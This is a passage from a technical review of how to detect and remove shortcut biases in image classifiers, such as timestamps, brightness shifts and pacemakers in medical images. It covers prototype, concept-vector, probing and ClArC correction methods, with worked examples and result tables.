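| Timestamp (10%) | ResNet50 | Outliers | Group | Prototype 0 |
| Brightness (10%) | VGG16 | Outliers | Not found | Prototype 3 |
| Pacemaker | VGG16 | Outliers | Outliers | No clear prototype |
| Insertion tube | VGG16 | Group | Group | Prototype 4, but no matching concept |

As in the invented example, the neurons that detect the static noise stood out, but the affected recordings did not, because they made up half of the class. The timestamp showed the opposite pattern, since it was rare among the samples but the neurons that respond to it did not stand out on the map.

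All four planted artifacts therefore looked unusual in at least one of the two searches. The insertion tube is the only artifact in the table that did not look unusual in either. Only one artifact was present in at least half of a class, so there is little direct evidence about very common biases.

Artifacts can also be harder to find by grouping heatmaps when their position varies. When Pahde and colleagues grouped the ordinary heatmaps for melanoma, the images with the black circle formed a cluster, but those with rulers, whose position varies, were scattered. When they grouped the relevance scores of an inner layer instead, the images with rulers also formed a cluster.

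The neuron searches also found rulers. DORA flagged neurons for rulers and white hair, and the distances between relevance scores revealed neurons for rulers and a bluish tint. In the class of ordinary moles, the relevance distances revealed neurons for band-aids, rulers and white hair or lines. Rulers and band-aids are distinct objects, so a few neurons may plausibly specialize in them. No group of neurons stood out for brightness, which affects the entire X-ray.

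### From a prototype to its neurons

PCX can reveal an artifact even when it is common, because a prototype can represent any share of a class. In the invented example with four recordings, PCX would produce two prototypes of equal weight. The noise neuron would have 75 percent of the relevance in one and none in the other.

Pahde and colleagues used PCX to trace a bias from a group of samples to the neurons behind it. The clearest case is the heart signals, where they fitted PCX only to the recordings with left ventricular hypertrophy and looked at the examples for each prototype. The examples for prototype 1 shared the static noise.

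The concepts with high average relevance for this prototype were neurons 125 and 180. Their example recordings showed that both responded mainly to the noise, and they were also the outliers in the neuron search. This agreement is reassuring, but both methods used relevance scores from the same network, so an error in the scores could have affected both.

Prototype 1 covered 50 percent of the test data, exactly the share of recordings with planted noise. The match is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that every recording in the group had the noise. The display also showed only the lead that contained the noise. Someone who didn't know which lead that was would have had to check all twelve.

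The same steps worked for two of the planted image artifacts. For the timestamp, prototype 0 led to neurons 910 and 499. For the black circle, prototype 2 led to neurons 979 and 543, according to the figure. The paper's text also gives 910 and 499 for the circle, but this appears to be a mistake, because the two networks were trained separately on different data and their neuron numbers have no reason to match.

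Brightness was a harder case. The search among neurons had found nothing, but prototype 3 for enlarged hearts seemed to represent the brightened X-rays. Its most relevant concepts were neurons 89 and 143. The example images for these neurons do not clearly show the brightness, so someone who saw only those images would probably not guess what the neurons respond to. The prototype is useful because it links the neurons to a group of X-rays in which the brightness is easier to see.

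But these X-rays were already a clear outlier in the sample search, so PCX only added the link to the neurons. Pahde and colleagues also knew which X-rays they had brightened. Someone who didn't know this would have to notice that one group was slightly brighter than the others and suspect that this mattered, which is much harder than spotting a timestamp.

### Where the prototypes miss the bias

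For pacemakers, PCX did worse than both outlier searches. X-rays with pacemakers appeared in several prototypes, and none isolated them. The list of concepts still revealed the artifact. Neuron 436, which seems to respond to pacemakers and similar artifacts, had high relevance in all the prototypes according to the text, or in most according to the figure's caption.

A concept with similar relevance in every prototype doesn't help to tell the prototypes apart. Suppose one prototype has 50 percent of its relevance on the heart's outline, 20 percent on the lungs and 30 percent on a pacemaker neuron, and another has 20, 50 and 30 percent. Comparing them highlights the outline and the lungs but not the pacemaker neuron, which has the same relevance in both. Finding such a bias requires looking at the most relevant concepts in each prototype, including those that all the prototypes share. Here,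 the pacemaker is part of the evidence in many predictions rather than a separate sub-strategy.

In the class "no disease", the examples for PCX prototype 4 all contained an insertion tube, so the prototype revealed the pattern. However, none of the concepts shown for it was related to the tube. The separate neuron search did find a set of neurons that focused on the tube, but it remains unclear how much the tube contributed to the predictions in this prototype. The images might also have something else in common, such as the part of the digestive tract they show.

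The most serious failure involved a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and exchanges information between them. When this network was trained on HyperKvasir with planted timestamps, the prototypes PCX produced all differed in clinically valid features, and none focused on the timestamp. Yet the network relied heavily on it. When the researchers added a timestamp to every test image, accuracy fell from 93 to 42 percent, and the share of healthy cases that the network classified as diseased rose from 1 to 70 percent.

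Pahde and colleagues don't explain this failure. One possible cause is the relevance scores, since the researchers note elsewhere that vision transformers lack reliable attribution methods of this kind. The neurons in the transformer's last layer are also harder to interpret than those in VGG16 or ResNet50 because their activations can be negative as well as positive, so a strong activation doesn't simply mean that a concept is present.

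However, PCX did find the artifact in a transformer trained on X-rays with planted brightness. Prototype 3 centered on the brightened images and led to neurons 371, 279 and 99. As with VGG16, the sample search revealed a clear cluster, but the neuron search found no outliers.

The researchers also used different layers of VGG16 for different artifacts: the tenth convolutional layer for pacemakers, the twelfth for brightness and the thirteenth for insertion tubes. Someone who doesn't know what to look for may have to repeat the search in several layers. Pahde and colleagues conclude that they detected all the artifacts they considered, but this refers to the combined results of several methods, and they already knew what the artifacts were. The experiments don't show how many a doctor without this knowledge would find, or how many harmless groups the doctor would have to inspect.

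### Deciding which patterns are biases

None of the searches can determine whether a pattern is medically valid. Anyone can see that a ruler or a timestamp is not, but colors are harder to judge. Pahde and colleagues treat the bluish tint in the melanoma images as an artifact, but they warn that a network may confuse colors that indicate a lesion with natural variation in skin tone. A neuron that responds to such a color could be responding partly to a valid sign of a lesion.

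The network used the same ruler neurons for melanoma and for benign keratosis, a harmless growth. After finding that a neuron detects rulers, one therefore also has to check whether it counts for or against each diagnosis, and whether the network makes mistakes because of it.

The search can also find patterns that nobody planted. Among the melanomas, the sample search found a second cluster with a different kind of black circle. For ordinary moles, PCX found a prototype that relied on red skin, with high relevance for neurons 1147 and 1737. A dermatologist would have to judge whether red skin is a valid reason to classify a lesion as a mole, because that can't be determined from the number of predictions that rely on it.

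## Biases spread over many neurons, 2025 and 2026

In the medical tests, PCX usually traced a bias to one, two or three neurons. A network can also spread a bias across more neurons, each with a smaller share of the relevance. Suppose eight channels are relevant to a diagnosis of an enlarged heart. Three respond to the heart and have 0.20 of the relevance each, and five respond to traces of a particular X-ray scanner and have 0.08 each. Someone who looks only at the top three channels will see only valid evidence, even though the scanner accounts for 5 × 0.08 = 0.40 of the total.

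Any one of the five channels would also be a poor detector of the affected X-rays. Suppose each channel's activation is 1 higher on average for X-rays from that scanner, and varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Ranking X-rays by a single channel then gives an AUC of 0.76. If the channels vary independently, their sum is 5 higher on average with a standard deviation of about 2.2, and ranking by the sum gives an AUC of 0.94. A direction in activation space is a weighted sum of this kind, so it can represent a bias that no single neuron represents well.

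### From a few suspects to a direction

Finding the right weights takes examples. SpRAy or PCX can supply a first set of suspicious images, and Pahde and colleagues describe a loop that starts from there. They label the suspects as biased and everything else as clean, and fit a CAV *h* to the two sets. Every image *x* then gets a bias score, the projection of its activations onto the CAV:

$$s_{\text{bias}}(x) = h^\top a(x)$$

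A person reviews the highest-scoring images labeled clean, corrects their labels and refits the CAV, repeating this until the labels stop changing. The published algorithm rechecks only images labeled clean, so a harmless image initially labeled as having the artifact keeps that label. The score can also use relevance instead of activations, which makes it depend on the class. This helps when a feature is an artifact for one diagnosis and valid evidence for another.

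There are two main ways to compute the CAV. The usual one, as in TCAV, trains a linear classifier. For images with activations *a<sub>i</sub>* and labels *t<sub>i</sub>* of 1 (biased) or −1 (clean), a support vector machine solves

$$\min_{h,\,b} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; 1 - t_i (h^\top a_i + b)\big) + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_2$$

The first term penalizes images on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and the second keeps the weights small. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed an alternative, the *pattern-CAV*, which measures how each neuron's activation varies with the label:

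$$h^{\text{pat}} = \frac{1}{n \, \sigma_t^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i - \bar{a})(t_i - \bar{t})$$

Here *ā* and *t̄* are averages and *σ<sub>t</sub>*² is the variance of the labels. With two labels, the pattern-CAV points from the average clean image to the average biased one.

The two methods can give quite different directions. In a hypothetical example, channel 1 responds to timestamps and brightness, and channel 2 responds only to brightness.

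| Image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, no timestamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bright, no timestamp | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Dark, timestamp | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bright, timestamp | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Adding a timestamp raises channel 1 by 1 and leaves channel 2 unchanged. The pattern-CAV, (1, 0), describes this change exactly, but it ranks the bright image without a timestamp above the dark one with a timestamp. The classifier's direction, (1, −1), subtracts the brightness and separates the two groups perfectly, so it is better for finding affected images. But it gives channel 2 a large weight even though timestamps don't affect that channel, and a correction along this direction would also change how the network represents brightness. The pattern-CAV is therefore better for describing or removing the artifact.

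Pahde and colleagues found the same trade-off in VGG16. They used skin images with added timestamps, X-rays of hands with added brightness, and computer-generated birds with interchangeable parts. Since they could produce each image with and without the artifact or part, they knew the true direction of the change. The pattern-CAV was closer to that direction in all 13 convolutional layers on all three datasets, but the classifier separated the images better.

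The difference can distort a TCAV test. Each class of the generated birds had one defining part, such as a particular wing, and the other parts were random, so the networks had to rely on the defining part. With pattern-CAVs, TCAV gave that part the maximum score in all three networks tested. With classifier CAVs, it gave the maximum score only in ResNet18 and understated how much VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 depended on the part.

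### Directions and single neurons compared

For their medical study, Pahde and colleagues chose classifier CAVs because they wanted to find affected images. They compared each CAV with the best single neuron in the same layer, which they selected on separate validation data. The table shows the AUC for two artifacts in chest X-rays at four depths of VGG16.

| Convolutional layer | Pacemaker, CAV | Pacemaker, best neuron | Brightness, CAV | Brightness, best neuron |
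|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 13 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Brightness is the clearest case of a bias spread over many neurons. In layer 4, the best single neuron is barely better than guessing at detecting the brightened X-rays, but a weighted sum of the layer's neurons, the concept activation vector (CAV), detects them almost perfectly. This may be why the search for unusual neurons missed the brightness artifact in VGG16. By layer 13, one neuron detects the brightened X-rays nearly as well as the CAV.

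In the pacemaker results, average precision rises from 0.16 in layer 4 to 0.87 in layer 10. Average precision depends heavily on how many of the top-ranked images are really affected. A person inspects only those images, so the practical difference between the layers is larger than the AUC suggests. A pacemaker is a complex object, and early layers mostly represent simple features such as edges.

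A single neuron can detect a concept better than a CAV. In the last block of ResNet50, one neuron found pacemakers with an AUC of 0.99 and an average precision of 0.95, while the CAV scored 0.95 and 0.77. If the network has a dedicated pacemaker neuron, a classifier that has to set a weight for every neuron in the layer can do worse than that neuron alone.

The researchers fitted these CAVs with existing artifact labels, or with full knowledge of which images they had altered. The results therefore show how well a direction works with good labels, but not how well the loop works from a handful of suspect images. Some evidence on the second point is encouraging. Among the images labeled free of rulers or pacemakers, examples near the top of the ranking turned out to contain ones that the labelers had missed.

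A CAV can also locate the artifact in an image. LRP starts from the product of each activation and its weight in the CAV and runs backward to the pixels. The best layer for localization isn't necessarily the best one for retrieval. For the black circle planted in skin images, the heatmaps covered only the edge of the circle, presumably because the networks used nothing else.

### Accurate probes for the wrong concept

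A *probe* is a classifier that detects a concept from activations. An AUC of 0.98 suggests that the probe's direction represents pacemakers, but it could represent something that usually appears with them. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) tested how serious this problem is, using 148 kinds of objects and a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet.

The researchers first trained an ordinary probe for each object, for example on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. Next they collected pictures without horses that the probe had wrongly classified as horse pictures, and trained a second probe to recognize those. Although the second probe was trained without any horse pictures, it distinguished real horse pictures from others nearly as well as the first. Averaged over all 148 objects, the second kind of probe was 74 percent accurate and the first 81 percent, where guessing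 would give 50.

The directions were similar too, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because the researchers chose the second set of pictures based on the first probe's mistakes. A picture mistaken for a horse might show a cow, which looks a bit like a horse, so the 74 percent need not come entirely from backgrounds. But the experiment shows that high accuracy is possible without any examples of the concept.

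The researchers propose three other measures. *Hard accuracy* is the probe's accuracy after they replace the background of each test picture with a random one. The *segmentation score* is the share of the positive evidence that falls on the object itself. *Augmentation robustness* measures how little the probe's output changes when they flip a picture, remove its color, add noise or change its background. For a CAV *v* of length 1 and a change in activations Δ*z<sub>i</sub>*, it is

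$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|v \cdot \Delta z_i|}{\lVert \Delta z_i \rVert}$$

This third measure is less informative than the others. All the probes scored above 0.9, but a random direction would probably score close to 1 too, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The table gives the other results for probes that use one weight per channel, regardless of position.

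| Type of CAV | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Pattern | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 |
| Fitted to the object's outline | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |

With random backgrounds, every type falls to within about 11 points of guessing. Pictures with swapped backgrounds look unnatural, which may account for part of the drop. The CAVs fitted to outlines hold up best, but fitting them requires a mask of the object in every training picture. They also can't represent biases such as a brightness shift.

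The pattern-CAV has the lowest hard accuracy here, although it was the most precise in *Navigating Neural Space*. This is probably because cars tend to appear with roads, while artificial timestamps don't appear with any particular feature. The pattern-CAV is a difference between averages, so it includes everything that differs between the two groups. In the timestamp example, suppose three quarters of the pictures with a timestamp were bright, but only a quarter of the others were. The pattern-CAV would then be (3, 2) instead of (1, 0).

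Real artifacts often occur alongside valid features. A pacemaker CAV fitted to all the X-rays could partly represent the enlarged hearts that often accompany pacemakers, so removing that direction could also remove valid evidence. Comparing only X-rays with the same diagnosis should reduce the problem.

### One gradient step on every mistake

The loop needs suspects to start, and someone has to recognize what they have in common. The method that Vitry and colleagues published in May 2026 needs only a set of images with the correct class labels, called the audit set, and the network's mistakes on it, with no labels for the bias.

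The method first finds concepts for each class by non-negative matrix factorization, as CRAFT does. Each concept is a mixture of channels, so five channels that usually rise together can form one concept. To find out which concepts are biases, the researchers look at two kinds of mistakes. For the class "landbird", these are landbirds that the network missed and waterbirds that it misclassified as landbirds (false alarms). They reason that a missed landbird still looks like a landbird, so it probably lacks the background the network associates with landbirds. A false alarm doesn't look like a landbird, so the network was probably responding to the background.

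For each mistake, they calculate how the activations *a* would have to change to reduce the error *L*, and take one step in that direction:

$$a' = a - d \, \nabla_a L$$

They then break down the activations into concepts before and after the step. Let *I<sub>k</sub>* be 1 if concept *k* is present and 0 if it is absent. The bias score is

$$S_k = \frac{1}{2} \left( \frac{1}{|FN|} \sum_{i \in FN} \big[ I_k(a'_i) - I_k(a_i) \big] + \frac{1}{|FP|} \sum_{i \in FP} \big[ I_k(a_i) - I_k(a'_i) \big] \right)$$

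where *FN* is the set of missed cases and *FP* the set of false alarms. A concept gets the maximum score of 1 if the step adds it to every missed case and removes it from every false alarm.

Suppose a network has two concepts for "landbird", wing shape and vegetation, and has made two mistakes. A step toward "landbird" adds 0.5 units of wing shape and 1 unit of vegetation, and a step away subtracts the same amounts.

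| Mistake | Wing, before and after | Vegetation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird over open water, missed | 2.0 → 2.5 | 0 → 1 |
| Waterbird in front of bamboo, false alarm | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Bias score | 0 | 1 |

The step strengthens the wing concept in the first picture, but this doesn't count because the wing was already present. The second picture had no landbird wing to remove. Vegetation appears in one picture and disappears from the other, so it gets the full score.

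The gradient may contribute less to the score than the formula suggests. Because the concepts come from the layer just before a linear output layer with two classes, the step runs along the same line for every image, in one direction for missed landbirds and the opposite direction for false alarms. The researchers also set the step size *d* to 20,000, which probably makes the step much larger than the original activations. If so, the score mainly measures how often a concept that raises the network's output for the class was absent from the missed cases and present in the false alarms.

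### What the flagged concepts were

The main tests used the two benchmarks described earlier. In the bird photographs of Waterbirds, the background matches the type of bird in 95 percent of training images. In the celebrity portraits of CelebA, the network classifies people as blond or not blond. The factorization gave ten concepts per class, and the researchers flagged every concept with a score above 0.55. They chose this threshold partly because the Waterbirds concepts above it consisted mostly of background, so they did use knowledge of the bias to set up the method.

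They flagged an average of 4.3 concepts on Waterbirds and 3.2 on CelebA. The paper doesn't say whether these counts are per class. They are probably totals for the whole network, because the count for a network that distinguishes ten digits was only 4.9. In that case, the 4.3 would be out of about 20 concepts.

On Waterbirds, the flagged concepts were easy to recognize. The most common ones showed dense vegetation for landbirds and open water for waterbirds. On CelebA, they showed hair, lips, eye make-up, foreheads and dark backgrounds. The flagged concepts there correlated weakly with gender (0.16), only slightly more than the other concepts did (0.12). The researchers suggest that gender is spread over the whole face, so concepts built from small crops capture only parts of it.

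To test whether the concepts mattered, the researchers removed them from the activations without retraining the network. The table shows each network's percent accuracy on the group of images where it did worst, such as landbirds in front of water.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 45.9 | 43.4 |
| Flagged concepts removed | 63.8 | 53.8 |
| Same number of random concepts removed | 43.7 | 45.4 |
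| Best retraining method with bias labels | 92.9 | 88.9 |

The gains of 17.9 and 10.4 points are averages over ten runs. Removing random concepts had little effect on average, so the score does pick out concepts that matter, though on CelebA the random removals varied widely from run to run. The worst group there is probably blond men. The test set has only 180 of them, so 10.4 points would be about 19 pictures. Retraining with labels for the bias worked far better on both datasets, but it requires knowing what the bias is. (The retraining figure for Waterbirds also comes from a larger network.)

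### Mistakes with other causes

The method assumes that most mistakes come from the bias. Suppose a share *q* of them do. In the rest, the missed landbirds have the expected vegetation but a branch hides the wing, and the false alarms are waterbirds that are over water but have wings like a landbird's. The scoring rule then gives vegetation a score of *q* and the wing a score of 1 − *q*. With a threshold of 0.55, the method flags vegetation if *q* is 0.6, but if *q* is 0.4 it flags the wing, which is the valid evidence.

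The share *q* may well fall below one half when the audit set has the same bias as the training data. Suppose 5 percent of the audit images break the pattern and the network gets half of these wrong, which makes 2.5 mistakes per 100 images. If it also gets 2 percent of the ordinary images wrong, that adds 1.9 mistakes, and *q* is 0.57. If it gets 4 percent of them wrong, *q* is only 0.40. The premise is most likely to hold for networks that rarely fail except because of the bias, but such networks also make few mistakes to learn from. Vitry and colleagues suggest using images chosen to make the network fail.

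Real mistakes have mixed causes. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) looked at images for which a network's class score was near zero, meaning the network was unsure. In CelebA, they expected these to include mislabelled images, unusual images and counterexamples to the bias.

Their test with artificial shapes supports looking at borderline cases. Squares were usually on the left in the training data. The six images with the highest score for "square" showed large squares, with no sign that position mattered. Of six images with a score near zero, three showed other shapes on the left, and some of the rest showed squares elsewhere. People who name a concept from its top examples could therefore miss a bias that is obvious among the borderline cases.

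In Vitry and colleagues' own tests on colored digits, the method also lowered accuracy when there was no color bias to find. For a network trained on digits with random colors, it still flagged 1.4 or 2.1 concepts on average, depending on the audit set. Removing these lowered the accuracy for the worst group from 88.3 percent to 82.4 or 75.5 percent.

In networks that did have a color bias, the flagged concepts matched the colors well. But removing them lowered the worst group's accuracy from 31.2 percent to between 15.0 and 30.4. The lowest figure came from an audit set with no link between color and digit, where the premise should hold best. Removing random concepts did even more damage, so the method had found something relevant. The researchers think color and shape were too entangled to remove one without the other.

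The method also never flagged a concept for the digit 9, which was usually gray. The network may have treated gray as the default, without a separate concept for it. The factorization only allows positive amounts, so it can't represent a bias that consists of the absence of a feature.

On CelebA, one of the concepts flagged as a bias for "not blond" showed only dark hair, which is what the network should use. Removing the flagged concepts helped the worst group, so the researchers argue that this concept contains some bias, though they can't tell what it is. But they removed all the flagged concepts together, so this one may have contributed nothing to the gain.

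### Searching neurons by meaning

A network can also rely on an invalid feature that has not yet caused a mistake. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) look for such features by comparing what each neuron responds to with what people expect the network to use.

SemanticLens collects the images that most activate a neuron, typically 30, and uses CRP to crop each one to the relevant part. A second model, such as CLIP, turns each crop into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A picture of a palm tree and the words "palm tree" get similar lists. The average of the lists for a neuron's crops, *ϑ<sub>k</sub>*, gives the neuron's position on a map of meanings, which people can search by typing a word.

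To check a class, a person writes down which features would be valid evidence for it. Each neuron then gets an alignment score:

$$a_k^{\text{valid}} = \max_{v} \big\{ s(\vartheta_v, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_0, \vartheta_k) \big\}$$

Here *s* is the cosine similarity, *ϑ<sub>v</sub>* is one of the listed features and *ϑ*<sub>0</sub> is an empty description. The same formula gives a second score for features the person already suspects are invalid. Neurons that are relevant to the class but match neither list are unexpected, and a person should look at them.

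For the ImageNet class "ox", the valid features included curved horns, a wide muzzle and a large, muscular body. The researchers found relevant neurons in a ResNet50 that matched none of these descriptions, including neurons for palm trees, Indian people and watermarks. Many training pictures show farmers plowing with oxen, often with palm trees behind them.

They then generated pictures that contained these features but no ox. When a picture contained only a palm tree, a person or a cart, the network's score for "ox" was nearly always lower than for real pictures of oxen, with an AUC above 0.98. For pictures of a person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half the time. Testing the features one at a time would therefore have made the bias look harmless.

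The map also helps with the problem of the five scanner channels. Neurons with similar meanings are close together on it even if they are in different layers, and the researchers add up the relevance of neurons that share a label. Five channels with a relevance of 0.08 each would then appear as one group with 0.40, if the second model detects what they have in common. It might miss a slight change in brightness, which people could hardly see in the example images either.

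When the researchers checked 26 more ImageNet classes, they found neurons for background or other invalid features in every one, including snow for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and a Black person for "steel drum". These results depend on the lists of valid features. A neuron can match nothing because it responds to several things, or because nobody thought to list a feature that is good evidence. In VGG16, a large share of the neurons matched neither list, partly because many respond to several unrelated things. People would therefore have to do far more of the checking themselves.

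## Planting and removing a bias to check the explanation, 2022 to 2026

People who test a method for finding biases usually know what the bias is, which makes it easier to recognize in a heatmap or a prototype. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations also help someone who doesn't know. It describes an engineer who has to check a network that detects arthritis on knee X-rays and doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the images.

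The researchers planted one of three artifacts in a single class of the training data: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a network had learned the artifact, they added it to images that the network assigned to other classes and counted how often its prediction switched to the class where the artifact had been planted. They called a network biased if this happened more than 85 percent of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10 percent of the time for all three artifacts.

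The researchers then compared explanations from the two kinds of network: heatmaps from four gradient-based methods, TCAV scores, and rankings of the training images that had most influenced a prediction. When they knew which artifact to look for, heatmaps and TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. On images without the artifact, which may be the only ones the engineer looks at, no method reliably distinguished a biased network from a normal one. Some heatmaps also highlighted an artifact that the network did not use.

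In a separate study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. No type of explanation helped them detect the bias unless they were warned about possible artifacts. Even then, only TCAV helped, and only for visible artifacts.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test SpRAy, PCX or any other method that groups explanations, and their results apply to such methods only in part. Grouping methods process all the training images of a class, so nobody has to find an image with the artifact by chance. But a group only stands out if other images differ from it. If every X-ray of a young child has the tag, as in one of the study's examples, the whole class may form a single group. The blur result applies more directly, because people still have to recognize what the images in a group have in common. The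 false alarm problem also applies more directly, because SpRAy and PCX start from attribution scores too.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal an unknown bias. It too compares biased networks with unbiased ones, but in practice the engineer has only one network and doesn't know whether it is biased.

### What insertion and removal can show

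Once a search has found a suspicious feature, researchers can test it more directly by adding it to images of other classes. If the network relies on the feature, its predictions should shift toward the class associated with that feature. If the explanation has also identified the right neurons or direction, suppressing them should reverse the shift without changing predictions for clean images.

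| Adding the artifact | Suppressing the concept | What this suggests | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes predictions | Undoes the change | The network uses the artifact, and the concept carries its effect | The concept may also include valid features |
| Changes predictions | Doesn't undo the change | The network uses the artifact | The concept may be wrong or incomplete, or the network may have no other strategy |
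| Has no effect | Has no effect | The artifact has little influence on its own | It may matter in combination with other features, or the copy may not resemble the real thing |
| Has no effect | Changes predictions | The concept represents something else that the network uses | What that is |

The picture of an ox cart under palm trees is an example of the third row, since the network rarely classified a palm tree or a cart alone as an ox. Even a change in predictions can have another cause, such as a pasted band-aid covering the skin lesion that the network needs to classify.

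Concept deletion, described earlier, measures only how far the output falls, and almost any damage to a network can lower its output. Damage is much less likely to restore correct answers, so a successful correction is stronger evidence that the explanation found the right concept.

### The Reveal to Revise cycle

In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues combined the search and the test in a cycle of four steps. They first look for a bias with SpRAy or with example images for individual concepts. Second, they fit a CAV to the affected images and use it to locate the artifact in each one. Third, they correct the network, and fourth, they measure how much it still relies on the artifact. They then repeat the cycle with the corrected network in case there are other biases.

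There are several ways to make the correction. *Right for the Right Reasons* (RRR) penalizes attention to a region. It needs a mask *m* that is 1 where the artifact is and 0 elsewhere, and it adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RRR}} = \big\lVert \nabla_x \log f(x) \circ m \big\rVert^2$$

The gradient measures how much each pixel affects the output, so the penalty is large if small changes to the artifact's pixels would change the prediction. This penalty can't work for a brightness shift, which isn't confined to one region of the image.

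The other methods belong to the ClArC family, which Anders and colleagues introduced along with their ranking of suspicious ImageNet classes. These methods work on a layer's activations *a* and use a CAV *v*, scaled here to a length of 1. RR-ClArC penalizes sensitivity along that direction, where *g* is the part of the network after the layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RR}} = \big( \nabla_a \, g(a) \cdot v \big)^2$$

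P-ClArC needs no training. It projects the direction out by giving every image the same activation along *v* as the average clean image, *z*:

$$a' = (I - v v^\top)\, a + v v^\top z = a - \big(v^\top a - v^\top z\big)\, v$$

An invented example with two channels shows how these methods differ. A polyp adds (5, 0) to the activations and a timestamp adds (3, 4), so the timestamp's direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The score for "disease" is the sum of the two activations, and the network diagnoses disease if the score is above 4. The clean training images of the class all show a polyp, so *z* is (5, 0), which has an activation of 3 along *v*.

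| Image | Activations | Original score | After projection | Score after projection | Score with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | (0, 0) | 0 | (1.8, 2.4) | 4.2 | 0 |
| Polyp | (5, 0) | 5 | (5, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Healthy, timestamp | (3, 4) | 7 | (1.8, 2.4) | 4.2 | 0 |
| Polyp, timestamp | (8, 4) | 12 | (5, 0) | 5 | 5 |

The last image has an activation of 8 along *v*, which is 5 too many, so P-ClArC subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). After the projection, the timestamp no longer affects any image's score. But the polyp now changes the score by 0.8 instead of 5, because part of its effect was along the same direction. All four scores are above 4, so the network diagnoses disease in all four cases.

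This damage to valid concepts is called *collateral damage*, and it would not occur if the two directions were perpendicular. A *reactive* version of P-ClArC limits the damage by correcting only images that meet a condition, such as containing the artifact according to the CAV. In the example, the clean images would keep their scores of 0 and 5, but the healthy patient with a timestamp would still get a score of 4.2 and a wrong diagnosis.

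RR-ClArC changes the network instead. The original weights of (1, 1) give a sensitivity of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 along *v*. Changing them to (1, −0.75) reduces the sensitivity to zero and produces the scores in the last column, which are all correct. The layer already contained enough information to tell polyps from timestamps, but P-ClArC can't use it because it leaves the later weights unchanged.

### Corrections in medical networks

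In their 2025 medical study, Pahde and colleagues applied these methods to the planted artifacts. They measured accuracy on a clean test set and on a biased one, in which every image had the artifact. Each cell of the table gives the percent accuracy on the clean set, then on the biased set. The uncorrected networks also had extra training, but without a penalty.

| Network and method | Black circle (skin) | Timestamp (digestive tract) | Brightness (chest) |
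|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, uncorrected | 85 / 25 | 97 / 67 | 83 / 53 |
| RRR | 82 / 73 | 97 / 96 | n/a |
| RR-ClArC | 82 / 64 | 96 / 95 | 83 / 82 |
| P-ClArC | 42 / 58 | 78 / 88 | 77 / 78 |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 84 / 59 | 97 / 89 | 83 / 78 |
| ResNet50, uncorrected | 87 / 28 | 97 / 62 | 81 / 44 |
| RRR | 84 / 51 | 97 / 82 | n/a |
| RR-ClArC | 86 / 76 | 97 / 96 | 82 / 79 |
| P-ClArC | 82 / 59 | 83 / 92 | 72 / 76 |
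| Reactive P-ClArC | 87 / 60 | 97 / 92 | 81 / 76 |

Every method considerably raised accuracy on biased data, and the best methods nearly closed the gap for the timestamp and the brightness shift. This is good evidence that the CAVs captured much of what these two networks used. But P-ClArC halved VGG16's accuracy on clean skin images. The reactive version avoided this without losing any accuracy on biased data.

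The RRR results use exact masks, which the researchers had because they planted the artifacts. Masks computed from the CAV worked almost as well for VGG16, with a biased accuracy of 73 percent for the circle and 95 percent for the timestamp. For ResNet50, they were 6 to 8 points worse.

The researchers also measured *artifact relevance* (the share of LRP relevance on the artifact) and the TCAV score for images with the artifact. A TCAV score of 0.5 counts as no reliance, so they report the distance from 0.5, which is at most 0.5.

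| | Artifact relevance, circle | Artifact relevance, timestamp | TCAV distance, circle | TCAV distance, timestamp | TCAV distance, brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, uncorrected | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| RRR | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.30 | n/a |
| RR-ClArC | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| P-ClArC | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| ResNet50, uncorrected | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
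| RRR | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.30 | n/a |
| RR-ClArC | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| P-ClArC | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

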